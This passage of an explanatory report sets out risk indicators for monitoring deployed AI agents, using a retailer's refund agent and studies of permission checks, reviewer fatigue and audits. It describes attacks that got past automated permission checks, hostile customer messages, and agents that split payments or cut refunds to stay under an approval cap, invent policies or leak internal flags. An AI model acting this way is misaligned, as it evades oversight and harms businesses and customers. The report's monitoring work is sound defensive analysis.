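A much-cited figure suggests that this kind of exposure is growing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The primary study is *How are AI agents used?* by Stein (2026), a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford. He collected 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something outside the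 agent. Fourteen people each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

The 27% and 65% are shares of downloads. Developers publish MCP tools in packages called servers, and Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download counts. He treated each download of a server as one use of every tool in it. The data don't show whether an agent then called the tool, and he cautions that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools. The trend is still probably real, because action tools' share of downloads also rose among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. But many action tools make changes that a user can easily undo, such as editing a file.

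Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 actual tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A model classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This doesn't conflict with the previous study, which counted installations of tools that can change something, not calls that can't be undone. Nearly half of the calls also came from software engineering, where earlier versions are usually easy to restore. The model classified 73% of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way, which Anthropic regards as an upper bound because the model tended to report human involvement where there was none.

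Neither figure is a suitable benchmark for the retailer. The refund agent's emails alone are a sixth of its calls, about twenty times Anthropic's 0.8%, because its job is to answer customers. A change in the retailer's own figure is more informative, but it can mislead. If a new prompt makes the agent read the order and the policy twice, an average case takes eight calls, and the share falls from 33% to about 25%. The number of payments and emails leaving the company hasn't changed, so the retailer should report that number next to the share. If the retailer labels every read as harmless, opening a stranger's record doesn't count as consequential, even though nobody can reverse a disclosure.

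### Changes since the last evaluation

Suppose the retailer last tested the refund agent on 1 June. Since then its engineers have edited the prompt twice and added a tool, and the supplier has updated the model, so the indicator is four.

Even a change that improves results on average can introduce new errors, so it calls for a new evaluation. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, looked for attacks that Anthropic's automatic permission check failed to stop. Anthropic then improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about the system it protects, and Apollo tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the old version would have missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old version would have caught. Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary work.

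Results can also go out of date even if the company that relies on them changes nothing. The same announcement compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents as of July 17. OpenAI released a new version of the tested feature before the announcement appeared on August 7, and the result might now be different, according to a footnote.

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline and plotting unusual behaviour alongside the dates of changes. This is a vendor's advice rather than a measured result. If the retailer edits the prompt every ten days, it never completes such a baseline for any version of the agent. It would do better to save its edits for one monthly release, or to rerun a fixed set of test cases after each edit.

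A plain count of changes is misleading because a corrected comma counts as much as a new model. It also misses any change the supplier makes to a model without renaming it. Running the same 50 test cases every night could help the retailer notice such a change, although a single different answer is weak evidence of one.

### Out-of-scope attempts and the meaning of a refusal

Other systems refused 450 of the refund agent's 300,000 tool calls last month. The rate is

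450 / 300,000 × 1,000 = 1.5 refused calls per 1,000

This only approximates the rate of out-of-scope attempts. Some refusals have nothing to do with scope, such as those caused by an expired password, and the retailer should remove them. The refusal log also leaves out attempts that succeeded, which include the most harmful ones. The retailer can find the needless record requests by comparing customer numbers, and excessive payments by comparing each refund with the amount the customer paid. An agent that retries one forbidden call 200 times adds 200 to the count, so the retailer should also report the number of cases with at least one attempt alongside the rate.

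Some evidence suggests that an agent can still commit a violation after a tool refuses one of its calls. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule-breaking by agents in realistic office work, describes five unusual types of violation with serious consequences. The tools blocked some of the attempts, such as signing in another person's name, but in every example the run still ended in a violation. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens, but they are a good reason for somebody to read the rest of the trace after a refusal.

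Comparisons between companies are much less useful. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and must request permission to do anything outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission and a second model denied seven. That is 0.7 denials per 1,000 actions, or about 10 per 1,000 requests. The refund agent's rate of 1.5 doesn't mean it behaves twice as badly, because the rate depends on where each company draws the boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the same feature, advises users to move the boundary if too many mundane actions need review, which would reduce the number of reviews even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

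#### When refused calls fall by two-thirds

Suppose refused calls drop from 450 to 150 in a month, on the same number of tool calls. The agent may have learned to stay in scope after a change of prompt. Or an engineer, tired of complaints about blocked cases, may have given it wider permissions. The refusal count is the same either way, but the out-of-scope calls that succeeded are not:

| | Previous month | If behaviour improved | If permissions widened |
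|---|---|---|---|
| Refused out-of-scope calls | 450 | 150 | 150 |
| Out-of-scope calls that succeeded | 150 | 50 | 450 |
| All attempts per 1,000 calls | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Share of attempts refused | 75% | 75% | 25% |

With wider permissions, the agent attempts as many out-of-scope actions as before, but three times as many succeed. Because fewer are refused, a manager who sees only the refusal count would think the team had reduced the risk. Reporting both the total number of attempts and the share refused solves this problem, provided that the definition of scope stays fixed when permissions change.

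If the retailer can't identify the successful attempts directly, it can apply the previous month's permissions to this month's calls and count how many the systems would have refused. A result near 150 points to better behaviour, and one near 450 points to looser permissions. The method is inexact because an agent usually does something different after a refusal. Counting only the first refusal in each case, for both months, reduces the error.

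Neither method works if each call is in scope but the calls together cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with this problem, which checks on single actions can't detect. For example, the refund agent could pay a $900 claim as two $450 refunds. Both are under the $500 cap, so the payment system allows them and the rate of out-of-scope attempts doesn't change. A check on the total paid per order would detect this.

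### Harmful errors in a random audit

An audit of completed cases comes closest to measuring wrongful refunds directly. If the retailer draws 400 completed cases at random and finds a wrongful refund in four, the harmful-error rate is 1%, which would correspond to about 500 wrongful refunds a month. The indicator lags, but the retailer can test all the others against it.

The cases need to be chosen at random, because an audit of only the 800 cases that the automatic check flagged would have put the error rate at 50%. A comparison published by Anthropic has this weakness, since it covers only coding sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automatic review. These are not error rates for ordinary sessions. The comparison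 between them is also uncertain, because the safety systems may not flag both kinds of session equally often.

An audit can also mislead if it looks only at outcomes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models as customer-service agents for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. GPT-5 did best, completing 79% of the shop's tasks. But when a judging model also reviewed how the agents had worked, it found violations, such as breaking a policy or telling the customer something untrue, in 27% to 78% of the successes, depending on the model and setting. The judge was GPT-5, one of the models under test, and all three models are now old. The range is therefore a poor guide to the retailer's own rate, but it is a strong reason to read traces as well as check refunds.

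Counting every violation would also be a mistake. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) automatically checked traces from an even older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 cases with a perfect outcome score. In 128 of 140 traces, the model broke the test's rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which would hardly have bothered a customer. Skipping the returns policy is more serious, even when the refund is valid.

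The retailer's auditors could therefore record for each case whether anybody was harmed and whether the agent skipped a step meant to prevent harm. Only the first answer counts toward the harmful-error rate. Auditors who checked only payments would pass the case with the mistyped order number. Even a thorough audit will probably miss serious access to records that happens only once a year.

### What an approval rate can hide

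At the retailer, people decide on the 2,000 refunds above $500. Suppose they approved 1,998 last month, or 99.9%. The agent may have asked for almost nothing unreasonable, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The number of bad requests behind the two rejections depends on the reviewers' detection rate. If both rejections were correct, it is 2 divided by that rate:

| Share of bad requests that reviewers catch | Bad requests in the month | Bad requests approved |
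|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | about 3 | about 1 |
| 13.6% | about 15 | about 13 |
| 5% | 40 | 38 |

The lower rates in the table are realistic for some reviewers. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. It had a research firm test 1,053 paid participants, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

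Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect, so the retailer's staff might do better. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't make people behave safely, but points out that the automatic check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. The decline over a session is more useful to the retailer, because one person who handles all 2,000 requests decides about 100 per working day and may have stopped paying attention by midday.

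However, a reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully the reviewer reads. The reviewing model that Trębacz and colleagues describe approved 99.1% of real requests, but it also denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. Anthropic's users approved a smaller share of requests, and Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous ones, although the tests differed too much for an exact comparison.

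#### Review time and planted requests

Review time helps to separate the two explanations. If it takes at least 30 seconds to read a customer's claim and the order, a median of four seconds means that reviewers aren't reading them. A longer time doesn't prove that they are, since a reviewer may have been doing something else while the case was open.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that measured both decision time and accuracy. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action, spent 142 seconds in total, or about 8 per prompt, and blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions. Another group decided only on the ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven excessive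 ones. They spent 12 seconds per prompt and blocked 53.9%. The second group may have taken longer per prompt because its mix of actions was harder, but it didn't block a larger share of the excessive ones.

A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could always allow it, never allow it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions the agent asked them about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so asking the retailer's reviewers whether they feel in control wouldn't settle the question either.

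The direct way to measure reviewers' attention is to plant requests that a careful reviewer would refuse, and to block the payment if someone approves one. If reviewers refuse 18 of 20 planted refunds, the 99.9% approval rate probably reflects a good agent, but not if they refuse only three. The planted requests should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because even inattentive reviewers would catch absurd claims. A second person could also recheck a random sample of approvals.

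What the reviewer sees also affects the result. The same Claude Code users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the agent's plans. A plan is easier to disagree with than a line of code, although plans may also contain more to object to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often approval works. They do suggest that the retailer's prompt should state the amount, the reason and the customer's earlier refunds.

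#### Approvals that never reach the log

The denominator of an approval rate can change unnoticed. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve one action, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. A single session-wide approval may cover a hundred actions, none of which appears in the log as a separate decision. The retailer should count the actions that run under these standing approvals, or its approval rate will cover a shrinking share of the agent's actions.

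Standing approvals become more common with experience. In its February study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next pause.) Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

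For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. An approval rate can therefore rise because the team is busy, even if the agent hasn't changed. The interruption rate is a useful supplement to the approval rate when a user is at the keyboard, but not for the refund agent, because nobody watches its 50,000 cases as they happen.

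### Time to detect and time to stop

When no person approves an action beforehand, the size of a loss depends on how long a fault lasts. The refund agent handles about 69 cases an hour, so the number of cases at risk is roughly

69 × (hours to detect + hours to stop)

In AISI's July incident, detection took up to three days and containment up to an hour. At the retailer, delays that long would put about 5,000 cases at risk before detection and another 69 before containment. Halving the detection time would spare about 2,500 cases, compared with about 35 for halving the containment time. If the retailer relied on a weekly audit that always caught the fault, detection would take an average of three and a half days, plus the time the auditors need.

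Typical detection times for companies' agents don't seem to be public, so the evidence comes from individual incidents. The time agents work between pauses gives some idea of how late a person might notice a problem. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who checks on the agent only when it pauses will usually be in time, but could be 45 minutes late in the longest runs.

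The average time to detect a fault is misleading because it includes only detected faults. Suppose five faults begin in one quarter. Monitoring catches four in an hour each and misses the fifth, so the retailer reports an average of one hour. In the next quarter, a better audit finds the fifth after 90 days, and the average for the five rises to 18 days even though detection has improved. Reporting the median and the longest time makes this rise easier to interpret.

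The retailer has few incidents a year, so it can also measure both times in a drill. It could add a fictitious customer to the database, have an engineer open the record through the agent's login at an unannounced hour, and note when somebody reacts. To measure the time to stop, it would switch the agent off and record how long it takes until the last tool call, including any payments already in the queue. The drill might show that the switch stops new cases but lets the queue run for another 40 minutes, which the retailer should know before it has to stop a run of wrongful refunds.

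## Indicators for particular uses

The eight general indicators would look much the same for an agent that pays refunds and one that writes code. Indicators for a particular use have to start from the harm that can happen in that use. *Causal analysis of operational risk for deriving effective key risk indicators* argues that financial institutions instead typically build KRIs from metrics they already have, and often make up for weak KRIs by monitoring more of them.

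### Working back from a loss

Beasley and colleagues recommend tracing a past loss back to the intermediate event that led directly to it, and then to the root cause that set off that event. Managers then look for an indicator at each stage.

One example is a company that breaches a loan covenant, a condition set by its lenders, such as a minimum ratio of earnings to interest. The intermediate event might be a fall in sales or a shortage of cash, which the company can track through sales trends, cash on hand and short-term borrowing. Root causes might include higher supply prices or a downturn in its customers' industries. A company that sees its cash shrinking has time to talk to its lenders before the breach. If it sees supply prices rising, it may be able to prevent the cash shortage.

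The earlier warning is also less reliable, since supply prices often rise without any breach. If a root cause can lead to the loss only through the intermediate event, then

P(loss | root cause) = P(intermediate event | root cause) × P(loss | intermediate event)

Neither factor can exceed 1, so a loss follows the root cause no more often than it follows the intermediate event, and usually much less often. Beasley and colleagues discuss the time gained more than this lower reliability, but they advise giving more weight to indicators that have forecast losses well in the past. They also warn that in-house experts may prefer the metrics they are used to.

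### Wrongful refunds, traced back

For the refund agent, two root causes of wrongful refunds are hostile text and unclear policy. Hostile text is anything in a customer's message meant to make the agent pay when it shouldn't, such as an instruction addressed to the model or a false claim that an employee has promised a refund.

| Stage | What happens | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause: hostile text | A message contains an instruction to the agent or a false claim | Such messages per 1,000 cases |
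| Root cause: unclear policy | A clause allows two readings | Unclear clauses that no system check enforces |
| Intermediate event: hostile text | The agent accepts the claim as fact | Refunds that rely on a promise no staff note confirms |
| Intermediate event: unclear policy | The agent picks a reading the retailer didn't intend | Test cases in which repeated runs disagree |
| Loss event | The retailer pays a refund it doesn't owe | Refunds clustered just under $500; refunds to a card that didn't pay for the order |

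Suppose 1,000 of the month's 50,000 cases contain a false claim of a promised refund. The agent accepts 60 of these claims (6%), and 45 of the 60 resulting refunds (75%) are wrongful. The root cause, a false claim, therefore leads to a wrongful refund in 4.5% of cases (0.06 × 0.75). This is well above the 1% rate for all cases, but investigating all 1,000 claims would reveal no wrongful refund in 955 of them. Investigating only the 60 cases where the agent accepted an unconfirmed promise would find the same 45 wrongful refunds with far less work.

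The root-cause indicator also gives less extra warning time than in the covenant example, because the agent may pay within a minute of reading the message. Its advantage appears only across multiple cases. If a trick spreads among customers, such messages may increase for several days before one works. By contrast, the retailer can look for an unclear clause in its returns policy before the first claim arrives.

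#### Hostile text

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests a version of the false promise. The agent has to summarise a support ticket in which the customer claims, in a comment, that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. The remedy at a refund desk is to check the claim against a record that customers can't write to.

Photos submitted as evidence can also be fake. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* describes a shopper who sent a bedding company photos of torn sheets, one of which carried the watermark of an AI image generator. Staff asked to see the damage on a video call, and the shopper never replied. The article also cites an industry estimate that about 14% of retail returns are fraudulent. That estimate covers every kind of fraud, so it doesn't show how many claims rely on generated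 images.

Some of the pressure may come from customers' own AI assistants. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports a simulation in which the testing company Vals AI told six assistants to recover a fare after the claims deadline had passed. Grok 4.7 produced 187 messages in 15 simulated days, and Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the passenger couldn't complete her bank's identity checks. Vals AI ran each model only once and told it to try everything possible, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens. They do suggest that a false statement may come from the assistant rather than from a dishonest customer. The retailer could try the number of messages per case as an indicator.

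#### Unclear policy

An unclear clause doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 15 unclear points in a simulated airline's written policy and two in a simulated shop's. The airline's gaps affected seven of its 50 tasks, in which agents could lose marks for a defensible reading of the policy, while the shop's gaps affected none of its 114 tasks. For example, the shop's policy allows one modification per order and doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts, but the system rejects any further change after a successful modification, so the agent never has to decide.

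The airline's rules were also more complicated, and Cao acknowledges that two cases can't separate the effect of complexity from that of system checks. Still, it makes sense for the retailer to count only the unclear clauses that its systems don't enforce. The payment system enforces the $500 cap, for instance, but no system can determine whether a coffee machine counts as "unused" after the customer has made one cup with it.

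*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on gaps of this kind in Amazon's real returns policy, using 40 return requests, each combined with ten simulated customer personalities. The models often disagreed on identical requests, although each was more consistent with itself than with the others. Repeating a case with one model can therefore make a clause look clearer than it is. In Cao's airline tests, results varied more between runs when a policy gap was involved, but in one task all 12 runs failed because the agents read a clause more strictly than the test's creators had. The retailer should also run its test cases on a second model, and have a person check the answers even when the runs agree.

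Borkakoty and colleagues also found that extraverted and neurotic customers received more favourable decisions than agreeable ones. The retailer could test for this effect by writing the same claim in a polite and an insistent tone and measuring the difference in refund rates. Regularly reading real conversations also helps. According to Downes, in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority suggests that an experienced person do this for AI agents that handle returns.

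None of these indicators would warn of a rule the agent has made up. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount within 90 days of buying a full-fare ticket. The airline had no such policy, and a tribunal ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. An indicator for made-up rules would be the share of refunds whose stated reason doesn't match any clause in the company's policy.

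#### Refunds just under the cap

A cap on refunds made without human approval gives both agents and customers a reason to stay below it. An agent trying to close a case may offer $499 for a $620 machine because the smaller refund needs no approval. Customers who discover the cap may choose claims that fall below it.

To look for this, the retailer can compare the number of refunds in two neighbouring bands. Suppose the agent normally pays 300 refunds a month between $450 and $475 and 280 between $475 and $500, but this month it pays 310 and 420. At the usual ratio, the upper band would hold about 289 refunds (310 × 280/300). The actual count is about 131 higher, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

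There may still be an innocent reason, such as a popular new appliance priced at $499. The retailer can rule this out by counting unapproved refunds of $450 to $500 for items that cost more than $500. This count includes claims that escaped human approval because the agent reduced the amount. It leaves out deliberate false claims on $480 items, so comparing the bands is still useful once the retailer has removed common prices. Both indicators are supported only by a plausible mechanism, and there seems to be no public measurement of how often agents reduce refunds in this way.

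Slightly more evidence supports tracking where refunds are sent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a tool that checks an agent's calls against written rules. In 1,368 runs of a simulated shop, the tool blocked 153 calls in 131 runs, including 24 that concerned the destination of a refund and 18 that concerned authentication. The agents still completed the task in 108 of the 131 runs, so a final success rate would have hidden most of the blocked calls. The simulation shows that agents make such errors, but not how often they would make them at the retailer.

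#### Lookups that don't match the customer

The same method works for the retailer's other harm. The loss event is opening a stranger's record without need, the intermediate event is a search that returns several customers, and the root causes are mistyped order numbers and a login that can open every record. The retailer can turn its comparison of customer numbers into a rate:

cases with a record lookup for a different customer ÷ all cases with a record lookup

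The result depends on how the retailer identifies the customer in each case. If the agent chooses the wrong one of two similar accounts and keeps using it, every lookup matches the customer number in the trace, even though the agent has read a stranger's record. The retailer should take the number from a source that the agent doesn't control, such as the account the customer is logged in to. Some mismatches are legitimate. For a gift return, the agent needs to open the buyer's order, so the retailer should label gift returns and count them separately.

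### A coding agent: reverted changes and review load

Suppose another of the retailer's agents writes code for its website. The loss event is a faulty change that harms customers, for example by charging them twice. The intermediate event is a reviewer approving the change without reading it properly, and a likely root cause is that the agent writes code faster than people can check it. A lagging indicator is the share of changes that engineers later undo, and a leading indicator is the number of changes per reviewer.

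The best evidence comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds it to the product.) By April 2026, the average developer was opening 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to AI itself. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause:

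| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 (baseline) | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat. This may mean that the company lost little by reducing human review, or that reverts are a poor measure of what it lost, since they don't capture unnoticed defects or code that will be hard to maintain. He et al. see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower damage. They studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

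A flat or falling revert rate can hide a rising number of reverts. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high as before, while pull requests were 1.8 times as high. If the retailer's engineers used to revert 20 of 1,000 changes, the same growth would give 28 reverts in 1,800 changes. The rate would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, even though customers might have seen eight more faults. The retailer should report both the revert rate and the number of reverts.

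Review load is therefore a reasonable leading indicator of weaker review, but there is no evidence yet that it predicts harm. It is also unclear how common the problem is at other companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI wrote it.

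Evidence on how much work each review takes is also mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

The retailer should split its review figures by type of change. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewers may reasonably be saving their attention for riskier work. One unreviewed change to the payment code matters more than ten unreviewed changes to test files, so the retailer could track unreviewed payment code changes separately.

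### A bank's onboarding agent: reversed decisions by group

A bank might use an agent to check new clients' identities and decide whether to open an account. The two loss events are accepting a client it should have refused, such as a money launderer, and refusing a legitimate one. Root causes could include identity documents that the agent rarely sees, names that resemble those on a sanctions list, and unclear rules on proof of address.

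A useful indicator is the share of decisions that a person reverses on review. The bank should calculate it separately for each customer group and for acceptances and refusals. Wrong acceptances and wrong refusals harm different people. Suppose reviewers recheck 400 random decisions on clients with domestic identity documents and 400 on clients with foreign ones. They reverse eight decisions in the first group (2%) and 32 in the second (8%). The second rate is four times the first, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 8.6 for the ratio. If foreign documents make up 5% of applications, the overall rate is only 2.3%, close to the 2% for domestic clients.

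Drawing 800 cases from all applications would have been less useful, because only about 40 would have involved foreign documents, with perhaps three reversals among them. Reviewing only complaints would be worse, because they may reveal wrongly refused applicants but not money launderers who were accepted. Reviewers should also make their own decision before they see the agent's, or a low reversal rate may just mean that they tend to agree with it.

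Evidence for the override rate as an indicator is thin. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) includes it among the things a business should measure when it introduces agents, but the paper is conceptual and has no new field data. The nearest worked example is a payments agent in *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025). A Policy Card is a machine-readable file that accompanies an agent. It lists what the agent may do, what it must refuse, what it must pass to a person, and which metrics to monitor.

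The payments agent must refuse a payment if the customer's identity check hasn't passed. If the payee's name partially matches a sanctions list, with a score of at least 0.6 and below 0.8, the agent must check with a person. The card's target is that no more than 1% of payment attempts break the rules over 30 days, and any transfer without an identity check triggers an immediate review. An onboarding agent could use a similar rule for partial matches. But if names from one region match the list more often, clients with those names will wait longer for their accounts. A target for all customers won't show this difference, so the bank would have to add a breakdown by group.

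### A clinical triage agent: the values in *Policy Cards*

Mavračić also gives a card for an agent that suggests how urgently a patient needs care. The loss event is that the agent treats an emergency as routine and the patient gets help too late. Root causes include missing readings of vital signs, such as pulse or blood pressure, and symptoms that the agent misjudges. Under the card, the agent may not diagnose or prescribe, and it must pass a case to a clinician if there is a warning symptom, any vital sign reading is missing, its confidence is below 0.8, or a patient aged 65 or over has chest pain.

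| Indicator in the card | Value |
|---|---|
| Median time until a clinician has taken over and reviewed a case | Target of 15 minutes over 30 days |
| Escalation precision: share of escalated cases that clinicians later judge warranted | Target of 0.9 over 30 days |
| Low confidence | Alert below 0.8 |
| Missing vital signs | Alert above 0 |
| Bias drift | Alert at 0.1 or more |
| Time to take down the patient's details | Alert above 300 seconds |
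| Diagnosis or prescription by the agent, or triage without vital signs | A single event counts as a failure |

Mavračić offers no outcome data to support these values, which illustrate what a card can contain. The software that validates a card checks that the file is complete and consistent but does not assess patient safety. He also disclaims any fitness for safety-critical use. A hospital could borrow the structure, but it would need its own evidence for figures such as 15 minutes or 0.9.

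Escalation precision could even mislead, because it says nothing about urgent patients whom the agent doesn't escalate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are urgent:

| | Escalated | Urgent among them | Precision | Urgent patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing agent | 60 | 54 | 90% | 46 |
| Cautious agent | 180 | 95 | 53% | 5 |

The sparing agent meets the target and misses 46 urgent patients, while the cautious agent fails it and misses five. The target also conflicts with the card's rule that the agent escalate every case with a missing vital sign, because many of those patients will turn out to be well. Precision is a reasonable measure of clinicians' workload, but the hospital also needs the detection rate, which it can estimate by having clinicians review a random sample of cases the agent called routine. The median time can stay at 15 minutes while almost half of the patients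 wait for hours, so the hospital should also report the longest waits.

### Does it catch what the general indicators miss?

A specific indicator is worth having if it catches harm that the general ones would miss, or would find too late. The retailer can test this with audited cases. Suppose random audits have covered 4,000 cases over ten months and found 40 wrongful refunds, of which the other general indicators had flagged 12. The retailer then applies each candidate to the same 4,000 cases:

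| Candidate | Cases flagged | Wrongful refunds among them | Not flagged by general indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $450–500 for an item that cost more than $500 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Refund that relies on an unconfirmed promise | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| More than five messages from the customer | 200 | 7 | 1 |

Flagging cases by refund amount and unconfirmed promises identifies nine additional wrongful refunds among 13 flagged cases, if no case appears in both counts. Flagging by number of messages identifies one additional wrongful refund among 200 cases, so this indicator fails the test even though wrongful refunds are more common in those cases than overall. Because the counts are so small, the retailer should repeat the test on later audits before relying on the result.

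Lookups that don't match the customer are worth reporting separately only if the retailer measures out-of-scope attempts by counting refused calls, because that count misses lookups that succeeded. If the retailer already compares the agent's traces with its permitted scope, the general indicator includes these mismatches, and reporting them again would count the same harm twice.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a clearer example of a leak that mismatches and refused calls wouldn't reveal. An agent handling a refund notes that it mustn't reveal the company's internal risk flags, then includes them in its reply to the customer. Neither indicator would detect this because the agent opened the right record and wrote to the right person. Searching outgoing messages for text from internal fields could detect it.

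Frequency is a poor substitute for this test when harm is rare. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), assessors commented on 674 answers by a customer-support agent, and their comments led to 14 candidate checks for recurring errors. The developers kept a check only if it flagged more than 5% of the agent's answers and a clearly higher share of them than of human operators' answers. This is a sensible way to find common faults that are typical of the agent, but it would discard a check for serious improper access to customers' records, which might find one case a year. For that harm, the retailer can rely on its test runs with a mistyped order number.

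## Choosing a small set and avoiding too much monitoring data

The retailer now has eight general indicators and about as many specific ones for its refund agent alone, and it runs seven other agents. Adding another metric is easy, but somebody has to read it, and any indicator that can raise an alarm will sometimes raise a false one.

### What makes an indicator worth keeping

The Institute of Operational Risk says an indicator should be relevant to a risk, measurable as a number, predictive, easy to monitor, auditable, and comparable over time or with peers. Most of these criteria apply to agents unchanged, but comparison with other companies is less useful because each company defines an agent's scope differently. Resistance to manipulation should be a separate criterion, since an agent's team can often improve a number without reducing the risk.

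The Institute declines to say how many indicators are enough. Having too few or too many makes the picture of risk unclear, and the right number depends on the key risks, the available data, the cost of extracting the data and the intended readers. The Institute also calls the idea of a universal "Top 10" a fallacy, because each organisation's exposure comes from its own mix of activities, strategy and culture. Exposure also differs between agents, so although the eight general indicators are candidates for every agent, few agents need all eight.

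Senior managers can impose indicators, which makes results easier to add up across departments, or each department can choose its own, which makes them fit better. The Institute favours a combination. Chou, Fulbright and colleagues describe how five large companies chose their indicators in *The Art & Science of Key Risk Indicators*. In three, the managers responsible for a risk developed its indicators, and in the other two a central risk team led the work. One company held two to four workshops per risk, each with six to eight experts and lasting two to four hours. That is up to 16 hours per expert for a single risk, which is a good reason to keep the list of key risks short. Two of the companies converted existing performance metrics into KRIs. Managers already accepted these metrics, but most were lagging.

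### From twelve candidates to six

The retailer can choose in four steps:

1. List the key risks. Here they are wrongful refunds and unnecessary access to customers' records.
2. Score each candidate from 0 to 2 on evidence, lead time, cost and resistance to manipulation. Ask separately whether a breach would change a decision, and drop the candidate if it wouldn't, whatever its score.
3. Where two candidates measure the same thing, keep the one that is closer to the harm or harder to manipulate.
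4. Check that every key risk has one indicator that measures the harm itself and one that moves earlier.

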